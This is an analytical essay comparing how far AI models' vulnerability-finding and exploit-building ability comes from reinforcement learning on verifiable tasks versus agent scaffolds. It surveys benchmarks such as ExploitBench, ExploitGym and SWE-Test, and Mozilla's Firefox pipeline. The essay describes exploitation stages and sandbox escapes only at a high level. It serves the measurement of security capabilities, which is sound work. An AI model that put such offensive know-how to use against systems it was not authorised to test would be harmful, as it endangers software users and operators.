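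*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training could create a new ability from old ones. The model gets better at small sub-tasks it can already solve, and these combine into long solutions that it did not produce before training. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each step right 20% of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.03% of attempts, so only about one in 200 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. But if the steps also appear separately in training tasks, 97% of groups on each step contain both successes and failures. Once training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the whole task 59% of the time.

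*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), by contrast, reports that RLVR changes what a model tends to output without reshaping its internal representations of errors in arithmetic. This new evidence fits the view of Yue and colleagues, but arithmetic is a narrow test. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and favours the middle position that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

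The two views have different practical consequences for bug finding. If training adds only reliability, an older model can find every bug that a newer one finds, given enough attempts, and training only reduces the number of attempts needed. Training might even harm a large search. Someone who runs an agent a thousand times on one program wants to find different bugs, and a trained model that keeps returning to the same few places would waste most of the runs. If training adds abilities, a newer model will find some bugs that the older one would miss in any practical number of attempts.

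Yue and colleagues' experiments can't settle this for security agents, because their models wrote an answer without running anything, whereas an agent can learn from a failed test and try another approach. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR may need interaction over many turns to go beyond the original model.

### Models trained on security tasks

The CTF-Dojo experiment isolated the gain from training fairly well, because Zhuo and colleagues used the same scaffold and 40-turn limit to test Qwen3 models of three sizes before and after training. The models attempted 323 capture-the-flag tasks from three benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, for high-school students; NYU CTF Bench, for university students; and Cybench, from professional competitions.

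The same team had already tried training without running any challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 published solutions. One language model played a competitor typing commands. Another, which could see the published solution, played the computer, making up its replies and occasionally giving hints. A program kept a run only if it ended with the right flag, and a language model also checked that the run agreed with the published solution. This produced 9,464 runs for training.

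| Model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 runs) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

CTF-Dojo raised the largest model's score from about 71 of the 323 tasks to 103. About half of the additional tasks came from the high-school benchmark, InterCode-CTF, where the score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. The score rose only from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench. It rose from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench, but that is a difference of five tasks out of 40.

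The trained 32B model also scored slightly higher than the models that produced its training runs, which scored 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tests. One likely reason is that it learned only from their successful runs, some of which had hints.

Cyber-Zero fits poorly with the verifiability thesis as an explanation of training gains. It produced larger gains than CTF-Dojo without running any programs, so nobody could check whether the commands would have worked. The knowledge came from write-ups by people who had solved the challenges, and the automatic check compared only the final flag. However, for the largest model, CTF-Dojo came close to the same result with about a twentieth as many runs. Real execution may make each run more valuable, but the two collections also differ in their challenges and in the models that produced the runs.

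In Cyber-Zero, trained models stayed ahead of the originals with up to five attempts per task. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained 14B model scored 7.7% with one attempt and 9.6% with two, compared with 2.0% and 3.0% for the original. Yue and colleagues found that original models could catch up with trained ones, but this usually took tens or hundreds of attempts, so five are too few to test whether the same happens here.

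Newer work trains directly on real vulnerabilities. In one part of Xiaomi's training, an agent receives a project's source code, a version it can run and the description of a known bug, and must construct an input that triggers the bug. OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs for this. The hard part is triggering the described bug rather than a different one. Xiaomi notes that causing some crash is fairly easy, since complex C and C++ projects have dozens within reach.

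Xiaomi's check compares the type of error and the function where it occurred in the sanitizer's report with those in the original report. *CyberFactory* (2026) instead uses the CyberGym benchmark's rule that an input must crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Xiaomi rejected this rule. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the rule rejects it. In a benchmark, this mistake loses the model a point, but in training it also teaches the model to avoid a correct solution. Xiaomi's rule can also be wrong, because it would accept a different bug of the same type in the same function.

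Xiaomi reports that both of its models improved steadily on its own cyber benchmark during training. But the same run included programming, office and visual tasks, so the improvement doesn't show how much the security tasks contributed.

*Antares* (2026) trains a model to locate vulnerabilities in a project. The model can read the files but not change them, and a program computes its reward. Developers can check the model's answers during training by using flaws whose locations are already recorded. A user with new code has no such record and so cannot make the same check, as in the earlier case of a device whose code a user can read but not run.

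In both projects, somebody had to find the bugs before a model could train on them. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about the whole field. The reward usually comes from labelled data, sanitizers, fuzzing or similar sources, so reinforcement learning "reshapes rather than eliminates the labeling problem". Fuzzers and sanitizers have left a large stock of confirmed memory errors. Developers have no comparable supply of flaws that never crash a program, such as a login page that admits the wrong person.

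### One budget for search and training

Wei and colleagues directly compared run-time methods with training. They gave an attacker eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor for AI work, at a cost of less than $36. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF. The model solved 58% of them with one attempt of up to 20 rounds per task.

| Use of the budget | What it paid for |
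|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| Longer attempts | 5 attempts of up to 50 rounds each |
| Better prompts | Up to 15 attempts, with advice drawn from earlier failures |
| Self-training | A retrained model and up to 3 attempts |
| Better workflow | A redesigned scaffold and up to 3 attempts |

For the better prompts, the model read the record of its latest failure and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold added this advice to the next prompt. This worked best of the five, raising the score by more than 40% over the single attempt, to above 80%. Some of that gain came from having more attempts, but plain repetition allowed about twice as many and still did worse, so the advice itself must have helped.

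For self-training, Wei and colleagues had the model attempt 54 practice tasks once each, then fine-tuned it on only the 33 successful runs, without using a stronger model or human solutions. After five passes through these runs, the model improved on the 36 test tasks at every number of attempts measured. After ten passes, it scored higher on the practice tasks with a single attempt, but its answers became less varied and it did worse at larger numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues describe the same pattern, though this experiment used security tasks and a simpler training method.

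The ranking depends on how many tasks the attacker has. Collecting the practice runs and training on them took about 6 of the 8 hours, and one attempt at all 36 test tasks with the trained model took 1.12 hours. For 36 tasks, training took about as long as five more attempts at each. For 3,600 similar tasks, one attempt at each would take 112 hours, and the same training would add only about 5%. The advice in the prompts applies to a single task, and the attacker has to spend time on it again for each new one.

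The ranking also depends on whether the attacker can try again. Repeated attempts and advice from earlier failures are of little use against the login page that locks accounts. The attacker can still train the model or redesign its workflow beforehand on a copy, or allow more rounds within the one attempt, though in this experiment more rounds stopped helping at 40. A good check is useful even against a target that allows only one attempt, as long as the attacker can practise on something similar first.

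### What Anthropic's account leaves open

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements, not to explicit security training. If so, Anthropic had no deliberate programme like Xiaomi's, but automatic checks may still have produced the skills through programming training.

Xiaomi says programming is particularly suited to reinforcement learning because tests can judge the results automatically. Its larger model's score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the training run. Ordinary programming tasks also overlap with security work. To repair a crash, an agent has to reproduce it, trace the bad value back through the code and confirm that the crash no longer occurs. Finding a memory error also involves the first two steps. A collection of real repairs will include some fixes for security flaws, even if nobody selected for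 them. In its statement, Anthropic doesn't say whether its programming tasks included any.

Zhuo and colleagues found evidence that software-engineering skills don't always carry over to security. Their Cyber-Zero tests included SWE-agent-LM-32B, which other researchers had trained on software-engineering tasks. It scored 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a related model without that training. The 7B version scored zero. They conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security.

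That conclusion seems too broad. The 7B model failed because it no longer followed basic instructions, which suggests it had adapted too closely to its original tasks. A model in that state would probably fail at most tasks in an unfamiliar scaffold. Xiaomi varies the scaffold during training to prevent this. A much larger model with more varied training may transfer its skills far better, so these results don't refute Anthropic's account. But they show that training on checked programming tasks can leave a model worse at security.

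Anthropic's account is also consistent with ordinary text having played a large role. Mythos Preview may have learned about kinds of bugs from descriptions and code, while programming practice mainly taught it to work through a long task without losing track. In that case, the checks would have helped it apply knowledge it had learned from text.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of one model, one with checked programming tasks and one without, and leave security tasks out of both. They could then use the same scaffold to test how well each copy finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic has the means to do this with its own models. Outsiders could try it on a smaller scale, since Xiaomi has released a 9-billion-parameter model, a set of training tasks with their checks, and the training software.

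## The same scaffold with a newer model

Developers have published comparisons in which a new model replaces an older one in the same scaffold. The results reflect everything that changed between the two releases, so they don't isolate the effect of training on checked tasks. Isolating it would take an experiment that gives this training to only one of two copies of the same model. The results also depend on what the test counts, how much computing each model used, and who ran the test.

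### Anthropic's scaffold

Carlini and colleagues searched for new vulnerabilities with the same scaffold their team had used for earlier models. The scaffold starts a container, isolated from the internet and other systems, that holds the target program and its source code. The coding agent Claude Code runs in the container with a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model then repeatedly makes guesses and tests them, and can add debugging code or start a debugger. It finishes by either stating that it found no bug or submitting a report with a proof of concept.

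As in the OpenBSD search, each agent starts from a different file, and the files the model rates most promising are searched first. The model rates files from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. At the end, a new run of the model reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This filters out reports of real bugs that affect almost nobody, which a sanitizer can't do.

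The model therefore chooses where to look, does the search, and judges the findings. Replacing it changes all three, so a count of reported vulnerabilities would mix their effects. Anthropic's two main comparisons between models largely avoid this problem because they fix the starting points and count crashes or working exploits.

### Crashes, control and exploits

The first comparison uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic grades the worst crash a model can produce on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over which instructions the program executes next (tier 5). In the April 2026 results, each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where these programs take in outside data.

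Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a few at tiers 3 and 4. It also took full control of ten fully patched targets.

The lower tiers mainly measure discovery, since nobody told the model where a bug was. Mythos Preview found between two and four times as many crashes as the older models. The range is wide because it's unclear whether the older models' tier-1 cases include their tier-2 cases. Tier 5 also requires exploitation, and the count rose from zero to ten, though only one run in 700 reached that tier. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many tokens each model used, so some of the gain may come from longer runs.

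The Firefox comparison gives newer models the earlier test in which Opus 4.6 built two exploits from Firefox crashes it had found. It does not cover discovery. According to *Firefox 147*, notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the test covers 50 crash categories with five attempts at each. Anthropic later used the same test in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | Attempts with at least partial success |
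|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 90.0% |

A partial success means that the model controlled a value in one of the processor's registers, a step towards running its own code. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Opus 4.6 would need about 160 attempts to match the 72.4% chance that Mythos Preview had on a single attempt. Because this estimate is based on two successes, the true number could be from about 45 to 1,300.

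The 181 exploits came from fewer than 181 bugs. Each attempt starts from one category, but the model can examine the other crashes and choose the most promising. The notes include a separate analysis without the top two bugs, which suggests that a few bugs accounted for many of the successes. A model that always picks the best bug will score very well on this test but could score much lower on the others.

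The difference was smaller on tests closer to discovery. *Section 3*, from the same notes, gives scores on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw. With one attempt per task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview 0.83. The difference may be smaller partly because a model that already solves two-thirds of the tasks has little room to improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* makes this point about the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on many of them were close to the maximum, which could have hidden a large gap in exploitation.

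### One harness for nine models

Anthropic ran both of those comparisons itself. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a public test that runs models from several companies in a single harness. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for programs). The model receives a description of the flaw and the code change that repaired it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns, each with one round of model output and one tool call.

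The test divides exploitation into 16 steps, and a program checks each one. The model must first reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. It then has to gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's objects. Next it must read or change memory outside the sandbox, and finally run code of its choosing. V8's normal defences stay on throughout.

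The table shows results for five of the nine models without any prompting during the run. A flaw counts toward a stage if at least one of three attempts reached that stage.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained controlled access inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
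| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Mythos Preview triggered about one and a half times as many flaws as Opus 4.7. It ran its own code on 18, which none of the other eight models did in this harness.

The often-quoted figure of 21 comes from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which combines these results with a second set. In the second set, the harness urged a model to continue if it stopped early, or to wrap up when its turns were running out, and Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws. Combining the sets gave each flaw six attempts. Since the count was 18 without the urging and 16 with it, the three additional flaws probably came more from the extra attempts than from the urging.

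One other model, GPT-5.5, ran its own code, but only in Codex CLI, the coding agent from its developer, OpenAI. Lee and Brumley report that it succeeded on one flaw. Cheng and colleagues count two on the public leaderboard, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* also reports two. In this test, changing the model made far more difference than changing the scaffold.

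Models given equal turns still used different amounts of computing. The text they wrote per turn varied about threefold, and an attempt with Mythos Preview cost nearly seven times as much as one with Opus 4.7. Lee and Brumley chose turns because a spending limit would penalise models with high prices. But a model that writes more per turn also gets more chance to reason, so the gap doesn't measure the training gain at equal token budgets.

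Three Mythos Preview attempts cost about as much as 21 with Opus 4.7. None of Opus 4.7's 123 attempts in the table ended with the model running its own code, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Extra attempts might therefore have produced a few successes, though probably not many, since the model never got outside the sandbox in those 123. Lee and Brumley also found that the weaker models stalled with very different numbers of turns left, so the turn limit doesn't seem to have stopped them.

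Memorization is another possible explanation, because the flaws are public and people have written about them. The checker changes memory locations between rounds and requires the exploit to work in all three, so copying addresses from a published exploit fails. Of the submissions, 429 contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit for them. A model can still remember a technique, but this seems unlikely in one case, because Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and rejected as too complex.

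Anthropic ran the Claude models, including Mythos Preview, and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. A deterministic checker makes it hard to count a failed attempt as a success.

### ExploitGym and the length of a run

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task for 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build an exploit that reads a hidden flag. Another AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. In the main results, the model gets one two-hour attempt per flaw, with standard defences switched off.

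Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Each model ran in a recommended coding agent. Mythos Preview used Claude Code and GPT-5.5 used Codex CLI, so the agents may explain part of the difference between those two results. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 can be compared more directly because both used Claude Code and made about the same number of model calls per task (289 and 286). However, calls can differ in length, and Mythos Preview ran for longer.

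However, the models' instructions may have differed. Wang and colleagues write that an additional file adjusted the prompting for Mythos Preview, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Naptime showed that one added sentence can raise a score considerably, so the file could matter, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Anthropic also ran the trials of these two models and used only its own agent as the judge. For the models that Anthropic didn't run, judges from two companies scored the successful attempts, and people settled disagreements. The comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 is therefore better controlled. Both models used Codex CLI with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks with fewer calls on average (375 versus 444), although it cost about a third more. The largest change was in the Linux kernel, where successes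 rose from 1 to 22.

Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours for both Claude models. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The training gain between them therefore grew with more time, as in the UK AI Security Institute's fixed-budget tests.

Newer models don't always score higher. Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 7 flaws, fewer than Opus 4.6. In the records, it often concluded early that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped. It averaged 54 calls per task, about a fifth as many as Opus 4.6. A low score can therefore come from stopping early as well as from lack of skill. On ExploitBench, though, prompting Opus 4.7 to continue hardly changed its results.

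ExploitGym was also partly a test of discovery. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 came through a different vulnerability than the one it was given. In most such cases, models came across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally they gave up on the intended flaw and searched for a new one. The score of 157 excludes those 69 flags, which is appropriate for a test of exploitation but understates what the model could do to the program.

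Wang and colleagues switched on standard defences and reran only the tasks that each model had already solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 and Opus 4.6 on none. Mythos Preview had solved about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 without the defences and solved more than twice as many with them, so the measured gap between two models also depends on how well the target is defended.

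### Models from the summer of 2026

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports several of these tests on newer models. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the public harness but allowed 12 hours instead of five, so that slow models could use all their turns. Each model had 410 attempts, half of them with urging. Mythos 5 ran its own code in 132 attempts, Opus 5 in 99 and Opus 4.8 in two. These figures count successful attempts, so they can't be compared with the 18 flaws in the earlier table.

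The card also reports discovery and exploitation separately. On a smaller version of the OSS-Fuzz test, with about 830 entry points, Opus 5 caused at least a crash on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. But Opus 5 took full control of only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 crashed 38.5% of targets and took full control of none. Anthropic had selected entry points with known crashing inputs, which probably explains why these rates are much higher than in April.

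The time limit again affected the comparison. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit, but thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, that Opus 5 fell behind at six hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Its table lists Opus 5 at 70%, which matches Anthropic's figure for the share of steps completed. If OpenAI's scores also measure the share of steps completed, Astra completed every step on all 41 flaws, four months after Mythos Preview ran its own code on about half of them.

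OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company suspected older flaws might be familiar from training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August. Astra achieved code execution in 39.0% of attempts and Sol in 5.5%. Astra's result is a better guide to how it handles an unfamiliar flaw than its earlier score of 100%. However, the drop doesn't directly measure memorisation, because the new test counts only full code execution, which some of its flaws may not allow.

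A footnote in OpenAI's announcement shows how much the limit on turns matters. With a limit of 300 turns, Astra's success rate was about seven times Sol's. Sol's rate rose to 11.5% under looser limits, which would reduce the ratio to about 3.4. Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol, so extra tokens can't explain its lead here.

As with Anthropic's models, the difference was smaller for triggering flaws than for exploiting them. On SEC-bench Pro, which asks only for the intended crash, Sol scored 79.1% and Astra 85.4%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar pattern in broader security work. Astra completed 59% of the company's long, multi-stage attack scenarios on average and Sol completed 27%, while the differences on single tasks were smaller. Both models already did well on many single tasks, so a ceiling may again explain part of the contrast.

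### What a new release changes

All these results compare finished products. A new release can differ from the last in size, training text and reinforcement learning, so a test of the two models measures the combined effect. Lee and Brumley observe that results roughly followed size among the four Anthropic models they tested. OpenAI attributes Astra to research in pre-training (learning from large amounts of text and other data), reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks, and it said the same of Mythos Preview.

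Newer models do better in a fixed scaffold, as they should if automatic checks on programming tasks during training produced much of the progress. But a larger model trained on more text might also do better, so the improvement supports the training reading of the verifiability thesis only indirectly.

ExploitBench also shows that ease of checking doesn't determine the order in which models master tasks. A program reliably checks every stage, from triggering the flaw to running new code, but in May 2026 most of the models could trigger many of the flaws and exploit none of them. The later stages need more steps and a more exact understanding of memory, so a single attempt is much less likely to succeed. This is compatible with the training explanation if developers also need some successes to train on, because a model learns nothing from even a perfect check while every attempt fails.

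Lee and Brumley point out that their checker, which also gives credit for intermediate stages, could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They have published its code, so a developer can train on tasks built the same way, and later scores on the same 41 flaws may be harder to interpret.

### Mozilla changed both

In Mozilla's work on Firefox, the most prominent practical case, the model and the scaffold changed together. Mozilla had earlier used models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities in high-risk code only by reading the source. The results showed some promise, but there were too many false reports to do this on a large scale. Mozilla's later system lets a model write and run test cases, so it can discard suspected bugs that it can't reproduce.

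Mozilla built this system after Anthropic sent it the bugs from the Opus 4.6 search in February 2026. It used its existing fuzzing infrastructure as a base and began with small experiments in which Opus 4.6 looked for ways out of Firefox's process sandbox. Engineers watched the runs in real time and adjusted the prompts and logic. They then ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. They built a larger pipeline around this search to select where to look, remove duplicates, and track each bug until a fix reaches users.

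Mozilla says that Opus 4.6, running in this system, had already found an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but gives no count. Once the pipeline worked, replacing the model was trivial. According to Mozilla, a better model improves several stages of the pipeline because it finds more potential bugs, writes better test cases and explains the problems more clearly.

The public totals are 22 vulnerabilities for Opus 4.6 and 271 for Mythos Preview, a twelvefold increase. High-severity bugs rose about thirteenfold, from 14 to 180. But Anthropic ran the first search over two weeks, with Ben Asher and colleagues starting in the JavaScript engine before moving to other parts of the browser. Mozilla ran the second with its own pipeline and its engineers' knowledge. Its agents could also alter the code inside the sandboxed process to imitate an attacker who had already taken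 it over. Neither account gives the number of tokens or attempts, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the pipeline.

Searching second may even have lowered the newer model's total. By the time Mythos Preview started, Mozilla had fixed most of the bugs from the first search, which were presumably among the easier ones for a language model to find. A fair comparison would give both models the same version of Firefox, with none of those bugs fixed.

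Mozilla's figures for April 2026 allow a rough comparison of models within the same pipeline. Besides the 271 bugs, Mozilla fixed 111 others that it found internally. About a third of these came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the pipeline, and a third from methods such as fuzzing. Including the 271, Mythos Preview found roughly 308 of the fixed bugs and other models found roughly 37, a ratio of about eight to one. This ratio doesn't measure the training gain either, because Mozilla doesn't say how often it ran each model and may have given most of the work to the newest one.

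Mozilla could measure the gain from training by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in its finished pipeline on the same old version of Firefox, under equal conditions. To measure what the pipeline adds, it could also run Mythos Preview on that version with Anthropic's simpler scaffold. If the pipeline helps the newer model more than the older one, as Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, part of the increase will come from using the newer model and the pipeline together rather than from either change alone.

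## The same model with a different scaffold

Testers can measure what a scaffold adds by changing it while keeping the same model. On ExploitBench, changing the scaffold made far less difference than changing the model. In some other tests from 2026, changing either made about the same difference, and a scaffold change that helped one model a great deal often did little for another.

### One codebase and 24 configurations

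Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched a program in real use whose flaws nobody had made public. They call it Conduit, withholding its real name because some of the flaws are still unfixed. Conduit forwards requests to language model providers, and the search covered about 150 of its files. A sanitizer would not catch the two largest groups of flaws. The largest lets users bypass the program's own restrictions, and the second largest lets an attacker make the server contact an address of their choice.

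The scaffold was DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. It first searches the files for suspicious text patterns. An agent then reads the matching files and reports possible flaws, but its instructions forbid it to run the program. Finally, the same model reviews its reports in a new session and drops those it now rejects. Galea Curmi and Wilde merged reports of the same flaw and had a model from a different family review each new one. They counted a new flaw only after a proof of concept worked on an isolated copy of the program.

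Twenty-four configurations, run twice each, found 265 distinct security flaws. Even the most successful model, GLM-5.3, found only 160 in its two runs, and 38 of the 265 were each found by only one model. Repetition also helped, since an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. Expensive models did not always find more. GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 flaws per run at $0.11 each, while Claude Opus 5 found 76.5 at $1.34 each.

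These figures compare combinations of model, scaffold and settings, not models alone. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code's software, and most of the others in a minimal agent that only issues commands. Settings for how long a model reasons also differed.

### Reports that a model rejects itself

The self-review stage is an example of a filter without an automatic check. For 12 of the models, Galea Curmi and Wilde also examined the reports this stage had removed. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, of which 680 (55%) were correct.

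The loss was smaller than this suggests, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another report of the same flaw. After removing duplicates, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 3,979 real findings that the models kept and 455 (about 10% of the total) that they lost. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

The filter's quality varied a great deal. Two models had almost the same false-report rate for security flaws, 5.5% for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 5.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98.2% of its real findings, while DeepSeek's model kept only 77.4%. A user who sees only the final list can't tell whether a low false-report rate means that the model judges its reports well or that it throws many of them away.

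### Added context for four models

In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the first and last stages of DeepSec fixed and changed what the agent received when it read the files. They used four models: GPT-5.5, the cheaper but strong Composer-2.5, the mid-range GLM-5.1 and the small Gemma-4-31B.

The minimal prompt was a request, a few sentences long, to find security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt contained an instruction to think like an attacker, a list of about 27 kinds of flaw, and an explanation of what could make a suspicious line harmless. A third set-up used the engineered prompt plus a map of the code, which listed the points where outside data enters, which functions call which, and the risky operations that the data might reach. The information in the map came from CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a searchable database. The table gives the average number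 of confirmed security flaws per run.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and map | Gain from prompt alone | Gain from prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 8% | 0% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 134% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 62% | 96% |

Galea Curmi and Wilde's main result is that the gain shrinks steadily as models get stronger (last column). But that column combines the effects of the engineered prompt and the map. Adding the map to the prompt helped only Gemma and made the other three models do worse. The gains from the prompt alone do not shrink steadily. The steady decline in the last column also depends on measuring gains in percentages. Counted in flaws, Composer-2.5 gained slightly more from the prompt and map (14.5) than Gemma did (12.5).

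With a map built by another tool, Trailmark, GPT-5.5 found 91.0 flaws, its best result and 14% more than with the minimal prompt. The same map helped Composer-2.5 find only one more flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde had chosen the CodeQL map as their main test in advance, so they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. Still, GPT-5.5's 0% figure applies only to the CodeQL map, not to context in general.

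Context alone doesn't easily explain GLM-5.1's results. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried six kinds of added context with the engineered prompt, and the model found between 31.5 and 42 flaws with each. With the engineered prompt alone, it found 71.5. The model may have worked much longer in the prompt-only runs, which came from the experiment with 24 configurations. They cost $70.80 each, while the runs with added context cost $13 to $24. Composer-2.5 shows a similar difference in cost, so for both models part of the gain from the prompt may come from a larger budget.

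Two runs per set-up are also very few. With the prompt and map, GLM-5.1 found fewer flaws than with the minimal prompt in the first run (29 against 36) but more than twice as many in the second (55 against 25). GPT-5.5 found ten fewer flaws in one run and ten more in the other, for an average gain of zero. The results for Composer-2.5 and Gemma are more reliable, because both models improved in both runs.

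More findings sometimes came with a higher rate of false reports. GLM-5.1's false-report rate rose from 13.3% with the minimal prompt to 29.4% with the map prompt, while GPT-5.5's fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-5.5, the scaffold therefore reduced reviewing work but didn't find more flaws.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tried the map on 21 known flaws from CyberGym, all in C or C++ programs. They gave each model the right file but no description of the flaw. All four models found one or two more flaws with the map, which is weak evidence that the benefit carries over to other software. Both authors work at Georgian, an investment firm. They are releasing the scaffold and prompts, but outsiders can't repeat the search on Conduit while its identity remains secret.

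### Feedback and scaffold choice in SWE-Test

DeepSec's agents never ran the program, so that experiment could not measure how much trying things out helps. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, using a fuzzer to find 60 hard-to-reach branches in 16 C or C++ programs. A branch is a point where a program takes one path or another, such as a test for whether a name is longer than 15 letters. The agent must write an input that sends the program down the chosen path. The fuzzer had already reached each branch, so a solution always exists.

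In one version of the test, the agent has only the source code and submits its input without feedback. In the other, it can first try inputs on a checker, which returns a score showing how far the program got towards the right function and whether it took the branch. The tasks are otherwise the same.

| Model | Claude Code, no feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Terminus 2, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
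| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |

In Claude Code, feedback raised the average from 19.3% to 36.4%, and every model improved. The share of attempts that reached the right function rose from 62.6% to 75.2%, and the share of those that then took the right branch rose from 30.8% to 48.4%. In the badge example, reaching the function is like finding the bulk import, and taking the branch is like making the name long enough.

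Changing the scaffold affected scores as much as changing the model. Moving GLM-5.2 from Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold, to Claude Code raised its score by 31.7 points, which equals the gap between the best and worst of the seven models run in Claude Code. Models didn't always do best in their own developer's scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% in Kimi Code and Qwen3.7-Max solved 13.3% in Qwen Coder, but both did about twice as well in Claude Code, a competitor's scaffold.

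Kimi-K2.6 solved far more tasks in Kimi Code than in Terminus 2, even though a typical run used only about 68 tool calls in Kimi Code, compared with about 243 in Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues don't identify which features of the scaffolds caused the difference in tasks solved.

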